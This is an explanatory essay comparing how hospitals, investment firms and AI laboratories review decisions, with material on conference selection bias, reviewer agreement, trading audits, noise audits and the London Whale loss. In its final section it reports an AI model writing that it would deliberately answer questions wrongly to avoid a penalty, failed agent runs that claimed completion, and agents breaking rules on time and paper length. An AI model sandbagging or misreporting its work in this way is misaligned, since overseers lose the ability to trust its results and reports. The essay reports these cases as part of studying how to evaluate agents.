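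Suppose a department makes 1,000 decisions, 900 good and 100 bad, and that 5% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones end in harm. If the conference covers every case of harm, it includes 45 good decisions and 30 bad ones. The other 70 bad decisions caused no harm, so nobody discusses them. Bad decisions make up 40% of the conference's cases but only 10% of the department's decisions, so someone who knew the department only from its conference would think bad decisions were four times as common as they are.

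This sample also makes it hard to learn which habits are dangerous. If doctors had skipped a certain check in 40 of the 75 cases, the omission would look like a cause of harm even if they skipped it just as often for patients who did well.

Conferences also miss some bad outcomes. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which conferences covered fewer complications than quality databases such as the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, a US registry of surgical results. The proposed reasons include loose definitions of a complication, too few people to collect the data and too little time to present every case. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review for veterinarians, adds that staff may not know how to report an event or may have no anonymous way to report it.

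People may also hold cases back on purpose. A literature review for the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Healthcare found that when reporting was voluntary, participants were highly selective about what they submitted because they worried about confidentiality, lawsuits and embarrassment. The worst decisions may therefore be among the least likely to be reported.

Discussing near misses reduces the selection by outcome a little, because it adds some bad decisions that did no harm, though only those that somebody noticed. One surgical department reviews every patient discharged in the previous week at its weekly meeting, including those who recovered without trouble. This removes the selection but leaves less time for each patient. A laboratory that keeps all its agents' logs could instead draw a few decisions at random and discuss each one thoroughly.

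### Do conferences improve care?

Xiong and colleagues report that in one series of studies, deaths fell by 40% over four years after surgeons began reporting cases rigorously by fixed criteria. They also describe an intensive care study in which cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 patients and deaths from 34 to 24 per 1,000. But none of these hospitals was randomly assigned to hold conferences, so other changes may explain the improvement. The intensive care unit, for example, introduced an audit of patients along with its conference.

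How a group runs its meeting may matter more than whether it holds one. Xiong and colleagues argue that the traditional discussion of a list of problems is a poor way to find faults in a system, and the studies they reviewed had no common method for measuring errors. They recommend root cause analysis, in which the group establishes what happened, looks for contributing factors in the patient, the task, the team, the technology and the institution, makes a change, and checks whether it worked. Even with a structured analysis, a group can still focus on individuals. A paediatric surgery department that introduced one classed 79% of failures as individual, down from nearly all of them before.

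The Michigan template was an attempt to add such structure. The department surveyed attendees at three conferences before introducing it and at three afterward, and received 127 responses before and 61 after. Ratings rose on most of the eight questions. The largest gain, 0.63 standard deviations, was for explaining why the department had chosen the case. The smallest, 0.27, was for identifying corrective actions, arguably the part most likely to help future patients.

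These are ratings of presentations. One question was about better outcomes for patients, but the answers were the audience's opinions, and nobody compared complications or deaths before and after. There were half as many responses the second time, and people who liked the template may have been more likely to reply. The repaired software is better evidence that the meetings can help patients, though it is a single case.

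### Agreement between partners

A hospital that wants to grade care needs to know whether discussion makes the grades more reliable. One experiment tested this by comparing doctors who had discussed a record with each other to doctors who had discussed it in separate pairs.

Thirteen physicians made 741 structured implicit reviews of 95 hospital records. All the patients had suffered a severe adverse event linked to an abnormal laboratory result, such as kidney failure or a dangerous level of potassium. Each physician first rated alone how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care leading up to it had been. The physicians then met in pairs, discussed their differences, resolved factual discrepancies, and rated the record again.

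| Reliability | Partners, before | Partners, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did care cause the event? | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Partners agreed much more after talking, but their ratings barely moved closer to those of other pairs. If the hospital had compared only the partners' ratings with each other, it would have concluded that discussion had made the quality ratings far more reliable.

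Partners can agree because the record clearly shows good or bad care, or because they share a view that other doctors don't. Only the first kind of agreement carries over to a different pair. If the total variation in ratings is 1, the figure for different pairs estimates the record's share. Subtracting it from the partners' figure gives the share that comes from views held in common only within a pair:

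| Share of the variation in quality ratings | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between records | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Views shared only by partners | 0.35 − 0.14 = 0.21 | 0.58 − 0.17 = 0.41 |
| Views of one reviewer alone | 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 | 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 |

The share due to individual reviewers fell by 0.23. The share due to opinions the partners now held in common rose by 0.20, and the share due to the record rose by only 0.03.

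Before discussing a record, partners already agreed with each other more than with reviewers in other pairs. They had probably picked up each other's standards from earlier cases. A hospital that always used the same two reviewers would see them agree more and more, and could easily mistake this for growing skill.

Two people can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Suppose two pairs of reviewers read the same log and grade an agent's decision to drop an idea. In each pair, one reviewer gives it 2 out of 6 and the other gives it 5. The more persuasive reviewer is the one who gave 2 in the first pair and the one who gave 5 in the second, so the pairs settle on 2 and 5 respectively. The reviewers within each pair now agree, but the decision's grade depends on which pair graded it. If both pairs had compromised on 3.5, they would have agreed with each other too, but the laboratory could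 have got the same number by averaging the original scores without any discussion.

For the quality of care, the formula for averaging reviews shows how little the discussion bought. Averaging two partners' ratings halves only the part that belongs to each reviewer alone, so the reliability of their average after discussion is

0.17 / (0.17 + 0.41 + 0.42/2) = 0.22

For two reviewers from different pairs who never talk about the record, it is

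0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86/2) = 0.25

The difference is too small to prove that reviewing without discussion is better, but the discussion took extra time and brought no clear gain. A hospital that put the partners' 0.58 into the Spearman–Brown formula would wrongly conclude that their average had a reliability of 0.73. To avoid this mistake, it can collect each reviewer's rating before the discussion and calculate reliability from those ratings.

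### Larger groups

Edbril and Lagasse are more optimistic about discussion. They cite a 1998 study by Levine and colleagues, which Lagasse co-wrote, on group discussion and the reliability of structured peer review. They say the anesthesiology department's method had excellent reliability when the group discussed its cases, whereas several studies found that a structured form alone did not produce adequate agreement. They also report that severe outcomes didn't make the reviewers more likely to find human error.

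The department's own cases fit that last finding. The group blamed human error for 13 of the 229 disabling injuries (6%) and 77 of the 505 less serious outcomes (15%), so it wasn't harsher when the patient came to more harm. The group might have resisted outcome bias, but severe injuries may also be more common in patients who were already very ill, or doctors may hesitate to blame a colleague for a death.

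Edbril and Lagasse compared the verdicts of the department's review group with legal action. None of the 13 disabling injuries that the group blamed on human error led to a legal claim or a letter threatening one, and the group blamed human error for none of the 18 cases that did. Edbril and Lagasse think the legal system is more likely than the group to be wrong, partly because the group discussed each case and kept the same members for years.

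The experiment with pairs weakens this argument, because discussion and familiarity can raise agreement within a group without bringing the group closer to anyone else's view. A stronger test would give the same cases to a second department that discussed them separately. The group did attribute three deaths to its own members' errors, so it was at least willing to criticise them.

Scientists reviewing papers and grant applications show the same pattern as the pairs of physicians. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies in which separate groups discussed the same submission. Discussion increased agreement within each group but not between groups, where agreement often fell. One of those studies traced much of the difference to conversations about what the scores should mean, in which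 each group in effect worked out its own scale.

Stelmakh and colleagues tested another possible cause, that people follow whoever speaks first. They used 1,544 borderline papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then the least favourable to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. If reviewers followed the first speaker, papers in the first group should have done better, but they found no evidence that the order mattered.

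This is encouraging for anyone who wants machine learning researchers to discuss agents' logs, though the conditions were favourable. The reviewers had all submitted written reviews beforehand, and they discussed the paper online without knowing one another's names. In a hospital conference, by contrast, a trainee knows which senior colleague has just spoken and may not have committed to a view beforehand.

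### Anonymous votes

Doctors who vote anonymously after a discussion disagree a great deal. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (2009), an average of 49 people judged each of 22 cases. On average, 50% of them saw some problem with the quality of care, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across cases.

These figures give a rough kappa. If a share *p* of voters see a problem in a case, two voters chosen at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With the reported average and spread, that comes to about 61% over all the cases, compared with 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore only about 0.2, no better than many of the figures for doctors who review records alone. The discussion may still have helped, since the voters might have disagreed even more beforehand. But the low kappa suggests that the consensus a moderator hears at the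 end of a meeting can hide a lot of private disagreement.

Voters who identified an issue with the physician's care rarely called the care inappropriate. On average, 37% of voters identified an issue. Of those judgments, 72% were "appropriate," 26% were "controversial," and 2% were "inappropriate."

Trainees and attendings (fully qualified senior doctors) voted differently. Trainees had 3.58 times the odds of identifying an issue with the physician, so if 30% of attendings saw such an issue in a case, about 61% of trainees would. Trainees were also more likely to see problems in the system, but attendings had 2.53 times the odds of calling the care controversial or inappropriate. Trainees may notice more departures from what they have been taught, while attendings may be more confident about which ones matter. Either way, changing the mix of trainees and attendings would change the result.

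### Hospitals that stay strict or lenient

Whole hospitals, like pairs, may develop their own standards. At US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, peer review committees decide whether most experienced and competent clinicians would have, might have, or would not have handled a case differently. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (2022) compares the committees' findings at 136 medical centres with measures of each centre's quality.

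About 29% of the 13,515 reviews found that other clinicians would or might have acted differently. At individual centres in 2019, the figure ranged from 3.5% to nearly 70%. Centres with more critical findings did not score worse on the quality measures, although they should have if the committees were picking up differences in the general quality of care. Most measures showed no relationship, and the one exception was that centres with better processes of inpatient care had more critical findings.

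The best predictor of a centre's findings was its findings the year before. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* reports a correlation of 0.59, so the previous year's findings account for about 35% of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

One explanation is that each committee has its own idea of what a competent clinician would do. But a committee could also have a high rate of critical findings every year because its hospital sends it only the most suspicious cases. And a few hundred reviews of individual clinicians might reveal real problems that measures of the whole hospital miss. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a hospital shouldn't take a low number of critical findings as proof that its care is good.

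### Misread facts and new explanations

Discussion is most clearly useful when a reviewer has missed or misread an entry in the record, because a colleague, junior or senior, can point to it. The physicians who worked in pairs corrected such mistakes, but agreement between pairs barely rose, so misread facts probably caused only a small part of their disagreement. Still, correcting a misread record may change the verdict on that patient or agent.

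A group may also catch faults that most of its members missed. For *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers separately assessed studies of pandemic policies and then agreed on a rating for each. Chance-corrected agreement among their separate ratings of overall strength was only 0.16. In 21 of 27 cases, the agreed rating was the lowest any of the three had given, and in the other six it was one step higher.

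The researchers take this as a strong sign that discussion is better at finding problems. That is plausible, because a reviewer who has found a real flaw should be able to persuade two who missed it. But the ratings would look the same if the group had given way to its harshest member. Recording which flaw changed each reviewer's mind would let someone outside the group check whether it was real.

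The people who made a decision can add facts missing from the record. The literature review for the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Healthcare reports that a structured interview with the doctor gave better information than charts alone. It also found that panels helped identify what had contributed to poor care, and that serving on one was educational.

Groups are also good at suggesting explanations. A reviewer working alone from the Michigan patient's chart could have seen that a doctor had ordered the treatment but the patient hadn't received it, and might have blamed the ward staff. The trainees knew that the software was dropping the orders. The group doesn't need to agree on an explanation like that, because the hospital can test the software.

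## How trading decisions are audited

A trading audit compares what a trader did with an alternative the trader had at the same moment. Auditors can estimate from market prices how the alternative would have turned out, whereas doctors at a conference can usually only guess.

Suppose a manager sells a stock to raise cash. Over the next year it rises 10%, while the manager's other holdings rise 2% on average. Selling one of those other holdings at random instead would have kept the 10% gain and given up an average gain of 2%. The manager's choice therefore cost 8 percentage points, or $80,000 on a $1 million sale.

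A good purchase can hide this cost. If the manager put the cash into a stock that rose 15%, the new stock beat the old one by 5 points, and the swap looks like a success. But selling a random holding would have paid for the same purchase, and the gain would have been 13 points. Scoring the two trades separately shows that the purchase was good and the sale was poor.

The verdict also depends on what the auditor compares the sale with. If the market index rose 12% that year, an auditor who used the index as the benchmark would approve of the sale, because the stock rose 2 points less.

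### Two million sales

In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (2021), Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues scored 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales made in 783 portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The portfolios averaged $573 million, and most belonged to pension funds and similar clients. The data came from Inalytics, which monitors managers for such clients and employs one of the four authors. The managers in the study beat their benchmarks (the market indexes against which clients judge them) by about 2.6% a year.

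The scores follow the same logic as the example:

value of a purchase = return of the stock bought − average return of the holdings

value of a sale = average return of the holdings − return of the stock sold

The average over all the holdings is what a random choice would earn on average, so nobody has to draw stocks from a hat. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues also adjusted the returns for several kinds of risk that markets tend to reward, so that managers got no credit just for buying riskier stocks. The results are in percentage points, with standard errors (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) in brackets:

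| Time after the trade | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | +0.34 (0.04) | +0.03 (0.04) |
| 90 days | +0.58 (0.09) | −0.21 (0.09) |
| 180 days | +0.83 (0.15) | −0.50 (0.15) |
| 1 year | +1.16 (0.24) | −0.80 (0.20) |

After a year, the stocks that managers bought had returned 116 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than their other holdings. The stocks they sold had returned 80 basis points more than the ones they could have sold instead, so the managers would have done better by selling at random. An audit that stopped after a month would have found nothing wrong with the sales.

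The 80 basis points are a loss on each dollar sold, so the loss to the whole portfolio is smaller. Funds whose selling was one percentage point better had returns about 0.23 points higher, on average, relative to the benchmark. If better selling caused the higher returns, poor selling cost the average fund about 0.18 points a year.

The evidence for bad selling is firmer than the evidence for good buying. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues recalculated both results in ten other ways, and the one-year loss on sales stayed between 0.49 and 1.04 points. The gain on purchases fell to 0.46 points, slightly less than two standard errors from zero, when they left out the smallest 5% of stocks. They reported "clear evidence" of skill in buying in the working paper's abstract, but only "evidence" in the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2023.

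### Why good buyers might sell badly

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think that managers put their effort into buying. One manager told them that selling is "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". If managers don't study all their holdings before a sale, they may pick from the few that stand out. Consistent with this, managers were over 50% more likely to sell a stock whose recent return was among the best or worst in the portfolio than one with a middling return. They showed no such preference when buying. In the weeks when managers relied most on these extreme stocks, their sales fell 2.20 points short of random selling after a year. The shortfall was 0.28 points in the weeks when they relied on them least, which could easily be chance.

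Companies announce their earnings on dates known in advance, which gives managers a reason to look closely at a stock they already own. Sales of a stock on its earnings day did 1.54 points better over the following year than other sales. That suggests managers can sell well when they pay attention, but the standard error is 0.80, so the difference falls just short of the usual threshold of two standard errors.

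Purchases on earnings days were no better than other purchases, as we would expect if managers always pay attention when buying. But the standard error for that comparison is 1.02, so the data can't rule out an improvement as large as the one in sales. Managers also have fresh information on earnings days, so comparing those days with others can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of paying attention.

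Professional investors can fail to notice that they sell badly because the usual reports to managers and clients make a poor purchase much easier to spot than a poor sale. Once a stock is sold, it is no longer in the portfolio. One manager also deleted the names of sold stocks from the list of companies to research. It is similarly hard to spot when a research agent wrongly drops an idea, because its log contains no later results for that idea unless someone reruns the agent from the point where it was dropped.

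### Why the alternative is another holding

The managers in the study held little cash and weren't allowed to borrow or to bet against stocks they didn't own, so to pay for a purchase they had to sell something already in the portfolio. They could have sold a different holding instead, on the same day and with the same information. They couldn't have sold the index, because they mostly didn't hold it.

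A random choice among those holdings is also a modest standard, because it requires no foresight. The best possible sale would be a much harsher standard. The average portfolio had 78 stocks, and only one could be the worst performer over the next year, so a reviewer who expected the manager to sell that stock would find fault with almost every sale.

But a manager may have a good reason to sell a particular stock that has nothing to do with its expected return. Taxes are one such reason for private investors, though almost all of these portfolios were exempt. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues checked several others:

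| Possible reason for the sale | Check | Value of sales after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The manager needed cash for purchases | Compare the weeks with the most selling relative to buying with the weeks with the least | −1.44 and +0.23 |
| The client withdrew money | Compare the weeks with the largest withdrawals with the weeks with the largest deposits | −0.99 and −0.71 |
| The stock had become too volatile | Compare it only with similarly volatile holdings | −0.98 |
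| The position had grown too large | Compare it only with holdings of similar size | −0.86 |
| Other holdings were hard to sell | Leave out the 5% of stocks that were hardest to trade | −0.73 |

The need for cash explains why a manager sold something, but not why the manager chose a stock that went on to beat the others. The other reasons don't remove the loss either.

These checks could still miss some reasons for selling. A client might tell the manager to get out of tobacco companies, or the manager might own two banks whose shares would probably fall together and sell one to reduce the risk. A random sale would serve neither purpose, so comparing the manager's sale with a random one would make a sensible decision look poor whenever the stock sold then did well. The data include the trades and holdings but not the reasons. An agent's log usually includes some written reasoning, so a reviewer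 can at least check whether the agent dropped an idea because it looked weak or because the computing budget was running out.

### The cost of carrying out a decision

A manager can choose the right stock and still lose money in the course of buying it. To measure that loss, auditors compare the real portfolio with an imaginary "paper" portfolio, which gets every share the manager wanted at the market price when the manager decided, without fees. Jack Treynor suggested the comparison in 1981, and Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave the difference its name:

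implementation shortfall = return of the paper portfolio − return of the real portfolio

For a single order to buy, the shortfall in dollars is

shares bought × (average price paid − price at the decision) + shares not bought × (final price − price at the decision) + fees

Suppose a manager decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50.00. By the time the order reaches the trader, the price is $50.20. The trader buys 8,000 shares at an average of $50.50 and never gets the other 2,000. The price ends at $52.00, and fees come to $400. The paper portfolio gains 10,000 × $2.00 = $20,000. The real one gains 8,000 × $1.50 − $400 = $11,600, so the shortfall is $8,400.

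| Source of the shortfall | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the order reached the trader | 8,000 × $0.20 | $1,600 |
| Price rise while the trader was buying | 8,000 × $0.30 | $2,400 |
| Shares the trader never bought | 2,000 × $2.00 | $4,000 |
| Fees | | $400 |

Almost half of the cost comes from shares that the trader never bought, and a review of completed trades alone would miss that part. The calculation also depends on an honest record of when the manager decided. If the manager writes down the decision only when sending the order, the audit leaves out the cost of the delay.

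Blaming the trader for the whole $8,400 would be unfair. *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry*, a working paper from Boston College, argues that no single measure suits every purpose. Implementation shortfall measures the cost of carrying out an investment strategy. To judge the quality of the execution, an auditor can compare the price paid with the average price of all the day's trades in that stock, weighted by volume. If that average was $50.60, the trader paid 10 cents a share less than the average, even though the firm paid 50 cents more than it had hoped.

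The daily average also has a weakness, because it includes the trader's own purchases. A trader who did nearly all of the day's buying would match the average almost exactly, however badly they traded.

### Regular and rigorous review

FINRA, the organisation that oversees US brokers, requires them to review how well they execute customers' orders. Under its rule *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a broker must use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for an order, so that the customer gets as good a price as conditions allow. This standard applies to the broker's decision, so a broker who searched properly hasn't broken the rule just because the price fell an hour later.

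A broker that doesn't examine every order individually must hold "regular and rigorous" reviews at least once a quarter, separately for each security and each type of order. The broker compares the executions it got with those it could have got from competing markets. The rule lists eight factors to consider:

- how often customers got a better price than the best quote when the order arrived
- how often they got a worse one
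- the likelihood that orders with a price limit go through
- speed
- the size of the execution
- transaction costs
- what customers need and expect
- whether the broker fills orders itself or takes payment for sending them to a particular market

If the broker finds a material difference between markets, it must change where it sends orders or justify leaving things as they are.

This is close to structured implicit review, because the rule specifies what to examine but gives no formula for the verdict. Suppose a broker's usual market beats the best quote by an average of 0.5 cents a share, and a competitor beats it by 0.9 cents. Switching would save customers $20,000 a quarter on 5 million shares. If the competitor also leaves more orders unfilled, the broker has to judge whether the better price is worth the additional unfilled orders, and write down why.

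Brokers don't always do this well. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling* reports that some firms never compared their results with competing markets, while others ignored some of the factors or didn't review certain types of order. It recommends that firms also look at markets they don't send orders to. Otherwise they can't find out whether one of those markets is better, just as a reviewer who compares only the ideas an agent tried can't tell whether it overlooked a better one.

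Even in stock trading, the right benchmark isn't settled. Many brokers compare their prices with the best quotes across all exchanges. Another rule supports those quotes by generally preventing a market from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has proposed abolishing that rule. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) leaves the text of Rule 5310 unchanged for now, but asks brokers whether the best quotes would still be a good benchmark without the other rule, and whether an average price over a short period might be better.

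### How many decisions it takes to rule out luck

A sale that lost 8 points could have been a good decision, because stocks often move by more than that for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The Tilburg investors who paid their advisers more after a win were relying on a single result. An auditor needs the results of many decisions to learn much about the person who made them.

Suppose a firm counts a sale as a hit if it did better than a random sale would have, and that a manager without skill gets 50% hits. Over *n* independent decisions, the standard error of the hit rate is

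√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n

A hit rate of 55% is two standard errors above 50% when 2 × 0.5 / √n = 0.05, which gives *n* = 400. Smaller differences take far more decisions:

| Hit rate to tell apart from 50% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions needed | 10,000 | 2,500 | 400 | 100 | 25 |

Even 400 decisions aren't enough for a dependable test. A manager whose true rate is 55% will score below 55% about half the time, and needs around 800 decisions to have an 80% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above 50%. If a firm tests 100 unskilled managers on 400 decisions each, two or three will probably reach 55% by luck.

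The hit rate also ignores the size of gains and losses. A manager who gains 2 points on 55% of sales and loses 3 points on the rest loses 0.25 points on average. Measuring the average gain avoids that problem, but single results vary so much that it can take even more decisions. Suppose the value of one sale typically differs from the average by 30 points. To detect a loss of 0.80 points at two standard errors, an auditor needs

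(2 × 30 / 0.80)² = 5,625 independent sales

The managers in the study sold shares in about 10% of their 78 stocks each month, or roughly 95 sales a year. At that rate, it would take nearly 60 years to show that one manager sells as badly as the average. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues could detect the loss because they pooled hundreds of portfolios. Their result is good evidence that such managers sell badly as a group, but a pension fund can't use it to determine whether its own manager does.

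These calculations assume that the decisions are independent, but often they aren't. The study had two million sales, yet if the same 30-point spread applies, its standard error of 0.20 is what (30 / 0.20)² = 22,500 independent sales would give. The gap is partly because many sales depend on the same market movements, and partly because the study gave less weight to each trade by managers who traded often. Similarly, if a research agent drops six ideas because of one bug in its scoring code, a reviewer should count that as one mistake.

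### Giving several people the same case

Firms can avoid the problem of lucky outcomes by using a noise audit, which doesn't consider outcomes. Several professionals judge the same case independently, and the firm measures how much their answers differ. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but gave very different quotes.

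At one insurance company, the median difference between the premiums that underwriters set for identical policies was 55%. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay on a claim, it was 43%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports these figures from a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The three also asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was 10%.

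The percentage is the difference between two answers divided by their average. If one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700, the difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, which gives 55%.

The exact figures vary. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Noisy Business of the Law and Insurance Claims*, from a law firm, describes an audit of 50 underwriters that found a difference of about 50%, and nearer 60% when Kahneman's team repeated it at a second insurer. The audits also used few cases (five for the 55% figure, according to Readingraphics' summary of the book). But all the reported differences are several times what executives expected, so companies probably underestimate the problem.

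These errors don't cancel out for the insurer, which loses customers when premiums are too high and loses money on claims when premiums are too low. If one agent in a laboratory drops a good idea and another pursues a bad one, those errors don't cancel out either.

The intraclass correlation can be high even when underwriters' premiums differ by 55%. If the policies covered everything from a corner shop to an oil refinery, all the underwriters would charge the refinery far more, and most of the variation in premiums would come from real differences between the policies. Each customer's premium would still depend heavily on which underwriter got the file, so an insurer that wants to treat customers consistently should also look at the size of the difference.

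Noise audits also can't show who is right, since underwriters who all relied on the same outdated table of flood risks would agree closely.

### One loss at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The positions belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) and were so large that other traders called the person behind them the "London Whale". A task force of the bank's own managers investigated the losses and published its report in January 2013. Like a morbidity and mortality conference, the task force reviewed a single case because something had gone wrong.

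The task force had good records. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) lists emails and the office's trading history, position valuations and risk measures, as well as numerous interviews. It concluded that the office's judgment, execution and escalation (telling senior managers about a problem) were "poor" in the first quarter of 2012.

Dated records helped the task force establish what people thought at the time. According to the research centre CERF, the report follows the estimates of actual and possible losses through March and April 2012. When the bank announced its first-quarter results, senior managers knew about the positions but thought they were manageable, and chief executive Jamie Dimon called the affair a "tempest in a teapot". The estimates help reviewers avoid hindsight bias because they can judge whether Dimon's remark was reasonable given the numbers the bank had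 that week.

But the estimates may have been wrong when the office made them. Some of the bank's trading partners disputed how much collateral the positions required, which cast doubt on the office's valuations. A record from the time shows what people wrote down, and they may have had reasons to understate the loss they expected.

The records also showed that the office measured risk unreliably, which would have been a fault even if the trades had made money. It calculated its value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose over a short period, by hand in spreadsheets. ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) quotes the report's finding that the bank's own model reviewers had noted that this method was "error prone". Staff also copied and pasted data into spreadsheets without enough checking.

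ISG notes that the office had been profitable and apparently well controlled until then. An inquiry into one loss, like a conference that discusses only bad outcomes, can't show how dangerous such spreadsheets usually are.

Market prices also cannot show what would have happened if the office had sold earlier. Comparing a sale with a random alternative works when the trade is too small to move the market, but the Whale's trades were large enough to change prices. An earlier sale would therefore have led to different prices from the ones on record.

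Who carried out the review also matters. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, calls the review an "inside job" and points to its statement that its views on Dimon matched the conclusions "he himself has reached". The people who wrote the report worked for Dimon, though it did criticise him for not testing more thoroughly what others told him.

The bank took some steps to counter this. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to the SEC, states that a committee of the board did its own review with separate lawyers and an expert adviser. The committee agreed with the substance of the task force's report, and the board cut Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million. The notice also warns that others might focus on different facts or draw different conclusions.

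Two months later, the US Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) went through the same period month by month. Both reports found serious flaws in the trading, so this finding doesn't depend on the bank's judgment of itself. The Senate investigators also published about 600 pages of exhibits, so readers can check the report's account against the documents.

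## How research agents' logs are reviewed now

An AI agent's log contains far more than a trade record does. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it starts, such as its task, tools and any standing instructions. During execution, the model repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running code, and receives the result. The outputs are the finished work and its grade.

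| | Patient chart | Trade record | Agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Staff choose what to write down | Exact prices and times, usually without reasons | Software records actions and results automatically, but reasoning may be missing |
| Length | Notes on one hospital stay, or on a few years of visits | A few numbers per order | Often dozens of pages, sometimes thousands of steps |
| Written reasoning | Doctors' notes, often written after the event | Usually none | Usually written before the action, but not always the real reason |
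| Can anyone run it again? | No | No, though prices show roughly what a different small trade would have earned | Yes, but the agent may act differently |

Some logs contain little reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two of the nine models it studied rarely used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high". Reviewers of those runs have little to review except the actions and some short comments.

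A log can also contain more than the agent had in its context when it made a decision. During the TabPFN run, a software fault forced 14 resets. After each one, the agent had to resume work from its project files and a short summary of the error. A reviewer who reads the log from the beginning might expect the agent to remember an early result that was no longer in its context. The agent could have looked the result up, so forgetting it isn't a complete excuse, but the reviewer should know what the agent had in context at the time.

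An agent's written reasoning can reveal things that a grade would not. *Log analysis is necessary* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. But an agent's account of its own work can be wrong, so reviewers have to check it against the agent's code and results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

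The biggest advantage of an agent's log over a patient chart is that a laboratory can run the agent again. Ten runs would show whether the agent usually drops ideas after weak tests or did so only once. Repeating long projects is expensive, though. At $3,000 in model credits per run, ten runs would cost $30,000, plus any other computing costs.

### Grading the finished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method "shadow evaluation". They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training. One was the TabPFN question. The other, from a paper on "personas", was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers a model learns during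 training.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. For each question it had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped to set the budgets, and graded the resulting papers on a conference review form:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
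|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

This is structured implicit review of a finished paper, though the reviewers also criticized some of the agents' decisions. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five traits it studied. He also thought its main measurement might be circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then scored the model by counting words typical of that trait. Nguyen asked why the TabPFN agent had written its own version of a competing method when the original code was public.

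But a paper doesn't show everything that a log does. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. A reader of the finished paper could see that the approach was weak, but not how quickly the agent had chosen it.

Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had already answered the same question themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have biased the grades. Africa commented in his review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put this in a real review. A researcher who hadn't written a competing paper might not have objected.

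The rejections look sound. The reviewers praised the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own, so they weren't simply hostile. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them unread for that. Only one expert graded each paper, so there is no measure of agreement. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees given the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, but neither paper here had an overall score close to acceptance.

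Hiding the source might not have helped. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), eleven reviewers assessed research papers and AI-written proposals without being told which was which, and they labelled the AI proposals as AI-made in 86% of reviews. If they seldom gave human work the same label, they could usually tell the two apart.

### Five explanations for the failures

The grades show that the papers were poor. To find out why, the team and several helpers read the logs, partly with AI assistance, and named five failure modes:

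| Failure mode | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a publishable paper needs | Relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered criticism by adding caveats and making narrower claims |
| Ineffective backtracking | Reran experiments but never restarted the project, though they had the tools to do so |
| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of the model credits unspent |
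| Instruction drift | Broke rules on exploration time and paper length |

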